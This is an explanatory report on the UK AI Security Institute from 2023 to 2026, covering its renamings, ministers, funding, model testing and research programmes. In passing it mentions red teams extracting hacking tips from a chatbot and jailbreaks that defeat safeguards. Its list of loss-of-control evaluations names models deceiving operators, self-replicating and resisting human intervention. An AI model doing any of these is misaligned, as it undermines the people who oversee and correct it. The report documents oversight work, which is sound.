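# The UK AI Security Institute through changes of government and name, 2023–2026

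## What is the institute, and what had been built by the July 2024 election?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, study how to make the models safer and advise ministers on what they find. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

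Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers let the institute examine a model before release, which officials call pre-deployment testing. Researchers measure how much a model helps someone attempting a cyber attack, for instance, or test whether it could copy itself without human instruction. Other staff form red teams, which play the part of attackers and try to get past developers' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one red team that needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team then shared its results with OpenAI so that the company's engineers could try to fix the problem. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year.

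The institute cannot stop a company from releasing an AI system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until July 2026, set this limit at the start. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Its influence therefore depends on its expertise and on whether ministers and companies listen. In late November 2026, for example, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, and announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

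In under four years the organisation went through four names, two departments and three prime ministers.

| From | Name | Department | Prime minister | Cabinet minister in charge | Junior or AI minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan; Chloe Smith in June 2023 | Viscount Camrose |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | Sunak | Donelan | Camrose |
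| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Sunak | Donelan | Camrose |
| 5 July 2024 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle | Feryal Clark, from 7 July |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Starmer | Kyle | Clark |
| September 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kanishka Narayan, from 7 September |
| 20–22 July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Louise Haigh | Narayan, now attending Cabinet |

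The last row combines two events. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* (2026) reports that Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and removed Kendall the same day. Two days later, a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), named the institute's new home. Haigh's post is listed in the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Narayan was the only minister who kept the AI brief through the change. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists the institute in his Cabinet Office portfolio, and he was still AI minister at the start of December, when The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quoted his advice on cyber attacks.

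### How a British government changes hands

Only the first of the two changes of prime minister in the table followed a general election. Labour defeated the Conservatives on 4 July 2024, Sunak resigned the next day, and Starmer appointed his ministers over the following days. Camrose left the AI brief on 5 July and Clark took it over on 7 July, according to the Wikipedia entry *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists the institute by name among Clark's duties.

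This speed is possible because so few people leave. A secretary of state heads a typical department, with a few junior ministers. They bring in special advisers, political appointees whose posts end with the minister's. Almost everyone else is a permanent civil servant, including the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. Civil servants must be politically impartial and keep the same jobs when the government changes.

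The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, called itself a start-up but sat inside this structure from the beginning. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described it as functionally a part of DSIT. The department's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for how a department spends its money, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the rest. The Treasury applied its usual controls to the budget. An election would therefore remove the politicians above the team but leave the team, its managers and its accounts in place. The chair was more exposed because he reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and an election could remove both.

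During the pre-election period, the weeks between the calling of an election and polling day, ministers remain in office and essential business continues, but departments hold back new announcements and postpone decisions that a different government might want to make itself. Sunak called the 2024 election on 22 May, so public bodies had to publish any news before then or wait until July.

A prime minister can also change who a unit answers to without an election, by creating, merging or abolishing departments or moving functions between them. Whitehall calls this a machinery of government change, and it does not require a prior vote in Parliament. On 3 June 2025, Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*, told the House of Commons that responsibility for the cyber-security of government would pass from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, and that the change was "effective immediately". The reorganisation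 itself takes longer than the order. After the 2026 changes, the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that such moves take time and energy, and noted that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation when the next reorganisation began.

Some public bodies are protected against this by a statutory footing, which means that an Act of Parliament sets out their existence and powers, and ministers alone cannot remove either. A prime minister can change which department oversees Ofcom, the communications regulator, but closing it would take legislation. The institute has never had this protection. It is part of a department in law as well as in practice, so a minister can rename, shrink or close it without legislation. Renaming it involves little formality. The official record lists the *AI Safety Institute*, its third name, as a "sub organisation" of DSIT with the status "closed",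 the reason "changed name" and the date 14 February 2025.

Because civil servants stay in post when governments change, an election did not threaten the staff's jobs, but no law stopped ministers from changing or closing the institute. How much a new government would want to change it depended partly on what the institute had already built.

### From taskforce to institute

The government elected in July 2024 inherited a safety body, but the original plan was mainly to develop AI and promote its use. On 24 April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems trained on massive data sets and usable for many different tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Under the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), the money was to fund infrastructure for such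 models and procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers spoke of "sovereign" capabilities, economic growth and faster medical diagnosis. Safety was part of the plan, but mainly as a way to persuade businesses and the public to adopt the technology. Ministers modelled the organisation on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

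The emphasis shifted to safety within two months. By June Sunak had decided to host the first global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth was an investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), made safety research ahead of the summit a key focus for the coming months. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth had investments in the industry he was about to examine, so he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

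On 7 September the government changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems, including threats to public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The taskforce's duties did not change. According to the same statement, its researchers and civil servants were still responsible for strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses for frontier models in the public sector.

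The separation came at the summit Sunak held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Taskforce researchers opened it with short demonstrations of risk, and on the second day the government announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the safety research and model testing. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported for the trade publication Civil Service World that finding new uses for AI in the public sector and building up the country's AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

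This division probably mattered more for the institute's later survival than the change of name did. A government that cared about little besides growth and better public services could now pursue them through other teams in DSIT, without turning the institute back into what the April announcement had described. But the institute had lost the part of its mandate that was easiest to defend to a finance minister, and would have to justify itself by its research.

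DSIT gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Three functions followed: evaluating advanced systems, conducting basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation, in the department's definition, is a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail mark. The first ones would cover four areas:

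- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help a malicious person as well as an honest one, such as knowledge of biology or chemistry or skill in cyber attack;
- societal impacts, among them psychological harm, biased outputs and effects on democracy;
- the security of the systems themselves, including how well safeguards withstand a determined attacker;
- loss of control, which takes in a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate itself or resist human intervention.

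The scope was wide, and DSIT placed both "safety" and "security" within it from the first day.

DSIT cited the £100 million as evidence that Britain was providing more for AI safety than any other country. But ministers had announced this sum in April for infrastructure and procurement, and neither announcement separates the money for safety research from the rest. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the institute's own budget.

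### Hiring researchers and testing models

Hogarth published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, written like a founder's updates to investors. They are the best record of the institute's growth, but they present its work favourably because Hogarth was its chair and wrote them partly to recruit staff. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April.

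Hiring was the main obstacle. Pay for machine-learning researchers had risen far beyond what a department could offer, and the leading companies also had prestige and better computers. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI.

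| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | none reported |
| 7 September 2023 | no figure | over 50 years | first group named, no total |
| 30 October 2023 | no figure | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure | no figure |

The October figures come from Hogarth (2023), *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and the February figures from Hogarth (2024), *AI Safety Institute*. Years of experience are an awkward measure because one senior recruit can count for as much as several junior ones, and the switch to a headcount in February makes early growth hard to compare with later growth. Even so, growth clearly slowed. Combined experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit, then rose by only 12 per cent between November and January. In February Hogarth set a target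 of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024. The institute had a little over 30 in May, so it still had to find about 20 more, and most of the remaining months would fall under whichever government won the election.

Senior staff came from universities and the companies whose models the institute would test. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher, joined as research director in September 2023 and kept his post at Oxford. Jade Leung arrived in October from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing advanced AI, and was chief technology officer by May 2024. In February 2024 the institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and was best known for "debate", a proposed method of supervising very capable AI by having systems argue against each other before a human judge. Hogarth recalled a candidate telling him in July 2023 that the taskforce might never attract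 someone like Irving. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, also joined in February to lead work on societal impacts.

The institute had turnover among its senior researchers well before any change of government. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to set up the research programme, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced in October as a specialist in social harms, had moved to looser collaboration by February.

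Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Both were civil service jobs, so an election would not end his career in government. The external advisory board included independent scientists, among them the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and national security officials whose posts did not depend on which party was in power: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.

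By February 2024 the researchers had begun pre-deployment testing. In March the chancellor said in his Budget that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, though Hogarth's later account does not name the model or give results. The institute first published findings in May, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and the technical article that it introduced. In April, researchers had tested publicly available language models on cyber attack, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. In some fields the models could supply knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, and in others they struggled. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, got past the safeguards.

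The exercise showed that a government team could run such tests and publish on them. Every model tested was already in public use, so the exercise could not provide evidence on whether testing before release changed what companies did. It also did not cover societal impacts, which Hogarth had listed in February among the areas for testing.

Shortly before the fourth report came out, the institute released Inspect, its software library for testing what individual models can do. Hogarth offered it free to universities, companies and other governments, partly because he thought a shared tool would help institutions coordinate their work. This also made Inspect harder to undo than anything else the institute had produced, because other testers would keep their copies even if a minister cut the team that maintained it.

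The institute also announced that it would open an office in San Francisco to recruit American researchers and work closely with its US counterpart. The office was still only planned when Hogarth wrote. The open vacancies were in London, and he promised Californian ones soon.

### What a new government would inherit in May 2024

The fourth report appeared in the week of an AI summit in Seoul, the same week Sunak called the election. Much of what Hogarth listed was only weeks old or had yet to start.

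The institute had formed partnerships abroad. In November Singapore had agreed to collaborate on testing. In April Donelan and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, for the two countries' institutes to work together on testing, standards and research. A first agreement with Canada, which included routes for exchanging staff, followed in the week of the report. The institute also ran the secretariat for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a survey of the evidence. Bengio chaired it, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations had helped to prepare it. An interim version had come out the week before, and the final one was due before a summit in France, so a new government that wanted to drop the task would have to abandon an international commitment partway through.

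In November 2023, DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". A later government could use that condition to justify cutting the funding. Even without the condition, one government's spending plans do not bind the next.

| What existed in May 2024 | Condition | What held it in place |
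|---|---|---|
| Over 30 technical researchers, and the civil servants beside them | Short of the target of 50 to 60 | Posts inside DSIT, which outlasted its ministers |
| Chair, three research directors and a chief technology officer | No chief executive named in the fourth report, six months after DSIT promised to begin a search | Individual appointments |
| Testing programme in four technical areas | First public results; work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, under way | Staff expertise, and voluntary access to companies' models |
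| Inspect | Released free to all | Copies in other hands |
| Programme on society's resilience to AI risks | Ministerial announcement due in Seoul | Ministers' intention |
| San Francisco office | Announced, not yet open | Ministers' intention |
| Agreements with the United States, Canada and Singapore | The Canadian one new that week | Statements of intent |
| Secretariat of the international scientific report | Interim version published, final version due | A commitment to other countries |
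| Priority use of public supercomputers | Promised in November 2023 | DSIT's control of the computing programme |
| Annual funding to the end of the decade | Conditional on continued need | A policy statement |

Hardly any of this would have stopped a minister determined to close the institute. The researchers and test results were valuable, and closure would have caused some embarrassment abroad, but Labour could have dropped most of the items in the right-hand column without asking Parliament. Hogarth wrote that the institute sat within a wider strategy "driven by the Prime Minister and Secretary of State Michelle Donelan", both of whom were out of office within seven weeks.

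## What happened to its programmes when Labour took office in July 2024?

Labour came into government promising to strengthen the institute. The day after the election, the AI policy newsletter Transformer listed the party's commitments. The manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the incoming technology secretary, had said that Labour would put the institute on a statutory footing and legally require those companies to release their safety data.

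The Conservatives had preferred to leave companies' cooperation voluntary. Hogarth explained in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that they thought premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation, and that policymakers first needed a team that could measure the risks.

The parties therefore disagreed about what the law should require of companies, but both wanted government researchers to test the companies' models. Labour's plans made those researchers more useful. Transformer expected the promised law to formalise commitments that developers had made at the Seoul summit in May, including tests for dangerous capabilities, presumably in partnership with the institute. Closing the institute would have forced Labour to rebuild the expertise its policy needed.

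### Kyle's first months

Kyle did not reorganise the institute, but the department around it changed considerably. On 24 July 2024 Starmer moved three digital units from the Cabinet Office into DSIT, including the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which develops AI tools for public services. His statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), did not mention the institute. The institute stayed in DSIT, where more staff now worked on getting the public sector to use AI.

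Two days later Kyle announced his own priorities. According to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he had asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to increase growth and improve public services. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. A new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT would carry it out. Most of Kyle's statement concerned productivity, computing power and skills. Only one sentence mentioned the institute, promising legislation to give it "a permanent remit". Kyle did not mention its budget or change its duties.

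In the same month, Kyle sacked the senior policy adviser Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the institute, according to three unnamed sources who spoke to Martin Coulter of Reuters. Some people in the industry thought this was a mistake, though Gulf Today's *UK reshapes AI strategy to cut costs* (2024) noted that new administrations often bring in their own advisers.

The institute published little that summer. Its list of posts about the organisation has no entries between 20 May and 19 September 2024, then nine by 18 December. The pre-election period accounts for the first six weeks of the gap, and the arrival of new ministers and the summer holidays may account for the rest. The later announcements suggest that staff kept working during the gap, since few of these projects could have started from nothing in September.

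### Which programmes continued?

The fullest account of the institute's work under Labour is *Our First Year*, published on 13 November 2024 by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer. They were also recruiting, so their praise for the institute is weaker evidence than the dates and numbers they gave.

Model testing had expanded. Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models in the first year, about eight months of which fell under Sunak and four under Starmer. They did not say how many tests took place under each. Researchers now combined three methods:

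- automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick measure of its abilities;
- red-teaming by specialists in a particular threat, who work through detailed scenarios;
- human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials and measure whether people such as novices or computer science students get better at a potentially harmful task when they use AI.

The tests also covered effects on society, which the exercise published in May had left out. The institute had also become more open about some of its work. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in May that the institute would not say which companies' models it had tested, but in November and December it published evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, carried out jointly with its American counterpart.

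Inspect, the free testing software, also grew. In May, Hogarth was still asking people to try it. By November, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers were using it, and the institute had added dozens of ready-made evaluations that anyone could download and run straight away.

The grants programme made slower progress. Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, had been due to announce in Seoul a programme on society's resilience to AI. Under Labour it became grants for "systemic" safety, which covers risks from how people and institutions use AI as well as from the model itself. The institute opened applications on 15 October 2024, offering up to £200,000 for each project, and named 20 recipients the following April. In November 2024 it announced a cash bounty for people outside government who devised new tests of dangerous capabilities.

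Yoshua Bengio continued to lead work on the international scientific report, and the institute remained its secretariat. Kyle cited the report in the Commons on 20 November as evidence of British work on safety. Ilott and Leung promised that the final version would appear before the AI summit in Paris in early 2025, in line with the timetable Labour had inherited.

Two further projects began with the Sunak government's diplomacy in Seoul and developed under Labour. Sixteen companies had agreed there to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. On 19 September the institute published a call for submissions to an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will do this. At the conference, developers would be able to compare their approaches and researchers could help improve them. It had not yet taken place when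 Ilott and Leung wrote in November.

Hogarth had also said in May that he wanted a network of safety institutes so that governments could share testing and standards work. By November there were ten institutes. Their network first met in San Francisco on 20 November, as Kyle told MPs that day (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). This was the clearest case of an aim from the Sunak period being put into practice under Starmer, although it depended as much on the other governments as on Britain.

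The San Francisco office was the only programme to lose momentum. The AI Security Institute had announced it in May, in *Announcing our San Francisco office*, and it was due to open that summer. In August, however, Coulter reported that the government was considering scrapping it. Its staff would have earned market rates, which Coulter put at more than $100,000 each. His source, an unnamed person close to DSIT, thought that curbing work on AI safety was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives.

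That is weak evidence of a cancellation, since it comes from one person describing a decision that ministers had not yet made. But Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in their review, even though the international network was about to meet in the same city. The institute's list of posts also has no announcement that the office had opened. The project had probably stalled by the end of 2024, whether or not anyone had formally ended it.

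| Programme | May 2024 | By mid-January 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | First public results, in four technical areas | 16 models evaluated by November; effects on society added | Grew |
| Inspect | Newly released | Dozens of evaluations added; in use by other governments and some developers | Grew |
| Research grants | Ministerial announcement due | Applications open since 15 October; no recipients named yet | Continued |
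| International scientific report | Interim version published | Final version promised before the Paris summit | Continued |
| Conference on safety frameworks | Companies' commitments made in Seoul | Call for submissions issued on 19 September | Launched under Labour |
| Network of institutes | An aim | First meeting held on 20 November | Launched under Labour |
| San Francisco office | Announced for the summer | Reportedly at risk in August; no opening announced | Stalled |

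### The computing projects Labour shelved

Labour did not treat every AI project it inherited this way. In early August 2024, the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that ministers would not go ahead with two computing projects the Conservatives had announced less than a year before. The larger was an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The university had expected it to be 50 times faster than any computer then in Britain and had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful public computers.

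DSIT said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion but never allocated it in the department's budget. Times Higher Education noted that the announcement came in the same week that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, warned of "tough choices" and claimed that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) recalled an earlier announcement of a combined £900 million for an exascale machine and the AI Research Resource.

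Labour and the Conservatives disagreed over whether Labour had cut anything. Kyle told the Commons on 2 September that he could not cut something that had never existed, because the Conservatives had not allocated "a single penny" to it. Later in the same debate Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, said the exascale project was fully funded. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, would have paid for it from a budget of nearly £9 billion a year, and Kyle's predecessor had told its chief executive in writing that the machine was a priority. By October Kyle was calling the Conservatives' promise a fraud on the scientific community.

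The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Griffith identified a large general budget that could have covered the cost, and evidence that ministers wanted the project, but no money set aside for it. Kyle therefore had good reason to say that the project lacked a dedicated budget, but he still chose not to fund it, which left Edinburgh with a building but without the machine.

The decision also affected the institute, because in November 2023 DSIT had promised it priority use of public supercomputers. The August decision cancelled a planned expansion of the computing power that the institute hoped to share, but the institute did not lose access to existing computers. According to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*, a separate £300 million for the AI Research Resource was already in place and would continue.

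### Why was the institute spared?

Kyle faced little pressure to explain why he had kept the institute. In that autumn's debates, the Conservatives attacked him over the supercomputer, while a Labour backbencher raised the institute in a friendly question. Any explanation of his decision has to rest largely on comparing what he kept with what he shelved.

The best-supported explanation is that the institute already had employees, tests under way and funding for 2024–25, so ministers could leave it alone without finding new money that year. They made the same distinction with the AI Research Resource, continuing the £300 million already budgeted and dropping the £500 million that was not. The San Francisco office had yet to open and would have been expensive to staff, which made it easier to cut.

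The grants are a partial exception. They were only a plan in May, yet the institute opened them to applicants in October. They were also cheap. Twenty awards at the maximum of £200,000 would cost £4 million, about 0.3 per cent of the money withdrawn from the computing projects. Closing the whole institute would also have saved little by comparison. Even the £100 million that Sunak announced in 2023, which was not all for safety research, was an eighth of the price of the Edinburgh machine.

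Labour's promises must also have mattered. Kyle had said that he would strengthen the institute, and his planned law would have made its work more important. Closing it in July would have meant abandoning that policy within weeks of winning the election. This helps to explain why ministers spoke of a permanent role for the institute instead of simply letting it continue. However, promising legislation cost the Treasury nothing in 2024, so the promise is weak evidence of how much the new government valued the work.

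Kyle could also defend the institute without sharing Sunak's interest in catastrophic risks. He told the Commons in September that people would embrace new technology only if they were safe and felt safe. The Conservatives had made a similar argument when they launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. This argument allowed a minister whose main concern was growth to treat safety research as part of growth policy. Coulter's source had expected Labour to distinguish itself by reining in safety work, but by the end of the year the institute's programmes were growing or continuing, apart from the office.

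### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's plan for the UK government, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), appeared on 13 January 2025. It was favourable to the institute, though Clifford was not impartial, having helped to organise the Bletchley summit. Three of the plan's 50 recommendations concerned the institute.

The main recommendation was that ministers should "continue to support and grow" the institute and expand its research on model evaluations, the basic science of safety and society's resilience. Clifford argued that the institute's success was giving Britain more influence abroad, and that it needed continued investment to attract the best researchers. He also wanted any new regulation to protect the institute's expertise and the trust it had earned from companies. This was a caution to Labour about its own plans for regulation, since a badly designed law could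 make companies less willing to cooperate.

His other two recommendations would have extended what the institute already did well. He advised ministers to learn from its recruitment record by creating a team to headhunt elite AI researchers, some of whom might join the institute, and to expand its systemic safety grants.

The government cautiously accepted all three. Its reply, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), left the institute's funding to the coming Spending Reviews, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. It did not repeat DSIT's promise of November 2023 to maintain annual funding until the end of the decade. DSIT would "seek to prioritise" more money for the grants, and would consider how to proceed with headhunting, using lessons from schemes at the Department for Business and Trade. The government still intended to make the institute a statutory body, but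 the consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly" in July had not yet begun.

The institute therefore entered 2025 with ministers' approval but no settled budget beyond the current plans. Its prospects for computing power had improved on paper, because the government promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the capacity of the AI Research Resource and accepted Clifford's target of a twentyfold expansion by 2030. Within six months of shelving the Conservatives' £500 million, Labour had its own plan with the same aim. The exascale project, however, was not revived in the same way. Clifford left it outside his review but urged ministers to settle the question quickly. They extended the life of an existing scientific supercomputer at Edinburgh until November 2026 and did not commit to a replacement on the scale originally planned.

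Kyle did not name the institute when he presented the plan to MPs in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He wrote that Britain had "led the world on AI safety" and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing the technology's opportunities. A new team would develop "sovereign" AI capabilities by helping British companies compete at the frontier, and would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce. Sunak's ministers had used the same model and much of the same language for the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Labour revived the taskforce's original economic mission but gave it to a separate team and left the institute to research safety.

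## What did the change from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 alter?

A month after the action plan appeared, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute's work "won't change". But DSIT said in the same release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs had been on the institute's list of research subjects when ministers founded it.

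Both statements are nearly true of the institute's research in February 2025, because its published work had moved away from bias a year earlier. They are harder to reconcile as descriptions of its remit, because the remit lost one subject and gained another.

### What Kyle announced

Kyle's main reason was that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), he added that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also repeated the economic argument he had made since taking office, that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

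In an interview for a video report by Brooksl, Peter Kyle said that in his six or seven months as technology secretary he had watched the institute examine the chemical, biological and radiological capabilities of new models, and that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month, ministers had said they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images.

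Kyle also named partners in defence and cyber-security. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, would help assess models' dual-use scientific abilities. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber-security. These links were not entirely new. DSIT had said in 2023 that the institute would draw on defence and national security expertise, and the director of GCHQ had sat on its advisory board from the start.

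Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (released for others to download and modify) or closed. Open models had been in scope since 2023, so the new part was the emphasis on where a model came from. Earlier in the speech, he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly AI could advance. Britain would share the test results with allies but would not discuss them in public.

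Kyle used "security" to cover more than deliberate attacks. He told the conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". The institute's founders had used the word much more narrowly. In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or disruption, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, almost everything Kyle described in Munich was safety research. He was using "security" in its everyday sense of national security and protection from crime, so the new name could cover most of the old work.

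On 24 February, Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a written statement that differed from DSIT's press release of ten days earlier. In the press release, DSIT had written that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI from that day. Kyle wrote that national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He added that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

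Kyle was firmer in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on" such issues because DSIT dealt with them elsewhere (Kyle, 2025). His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

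### How much work on bias had the institute done?

DSIT's plans of November 2023 covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination and possible tools for finding bias in training data. Sunak's government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

The published research was much smaller, consisting of two studies prepared for the Bletchley summit. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described them the following February in an account of its approach to evaluations. In the first study, researchers repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to newer and more varied models and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better pictures, but the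 stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

The second study tested career advice in a new way. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model advise them as if it were a friend. They varied each teenager's sex or parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent. The researchers chose career advice because bias in it could measurably affect what someone later earned.

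The institute warned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, and were not robust evaluations. It said future studies would concentrate on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning how AI affects users' mental state and beliefs. Before the renaming, DSIT advertised for a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* to study whether talking to a model changed people's mood or anxiety, or made them more likely to believe fake news and conspiracy theories.

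Bias was still part of the remit nearly two months after Labour took office. An AI Safety Institute advert that closed on 28 August 2024 gave "unequal outcomes" as an example of what its societal impacts team studied. The institute keeps some methods and results confidential, so it may have run bias tests that it did not publish. But the two bias studies it did publish were more than a year old when Kyle spoke in Munich.

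He had even less to exclude on freedom of speech. DSIT's founding plans covered disinformation and effects on democracy, but neither the plans nor the 2024 advert made freedom of speech a research subject.

### Research before and after

| Area | Before 14 February 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Research team in 2024 | "Dual-use science" in the 2025 research agenda | Continued |
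| Cyber attack | Research team in 2024 | More than 80 automated tests by spring 2025 | Continued |
| Safeguards | Research team in 2024 | Own section of the 2025 agenda | Continued |
| Loss of control | Research team in 2024 | Separate work on autonomous systems and on methods of control | Continued |
| Alignment | No separate team in the 2024 advert | Own section of the 2025 agenda, and a subject for grants | Expanded |
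| Crime | Online crime, as part of cyber research | Criminal misuse team; framework on fraud and cybercrime in February 2026 | Expanded |
| Psychological effects and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | "Human influence" research, with large studies of users | Continued |
| AI's effects on institutions | Call for grants in October 2024 | 20 grants awarded; "societal resilience" research | Expanded |
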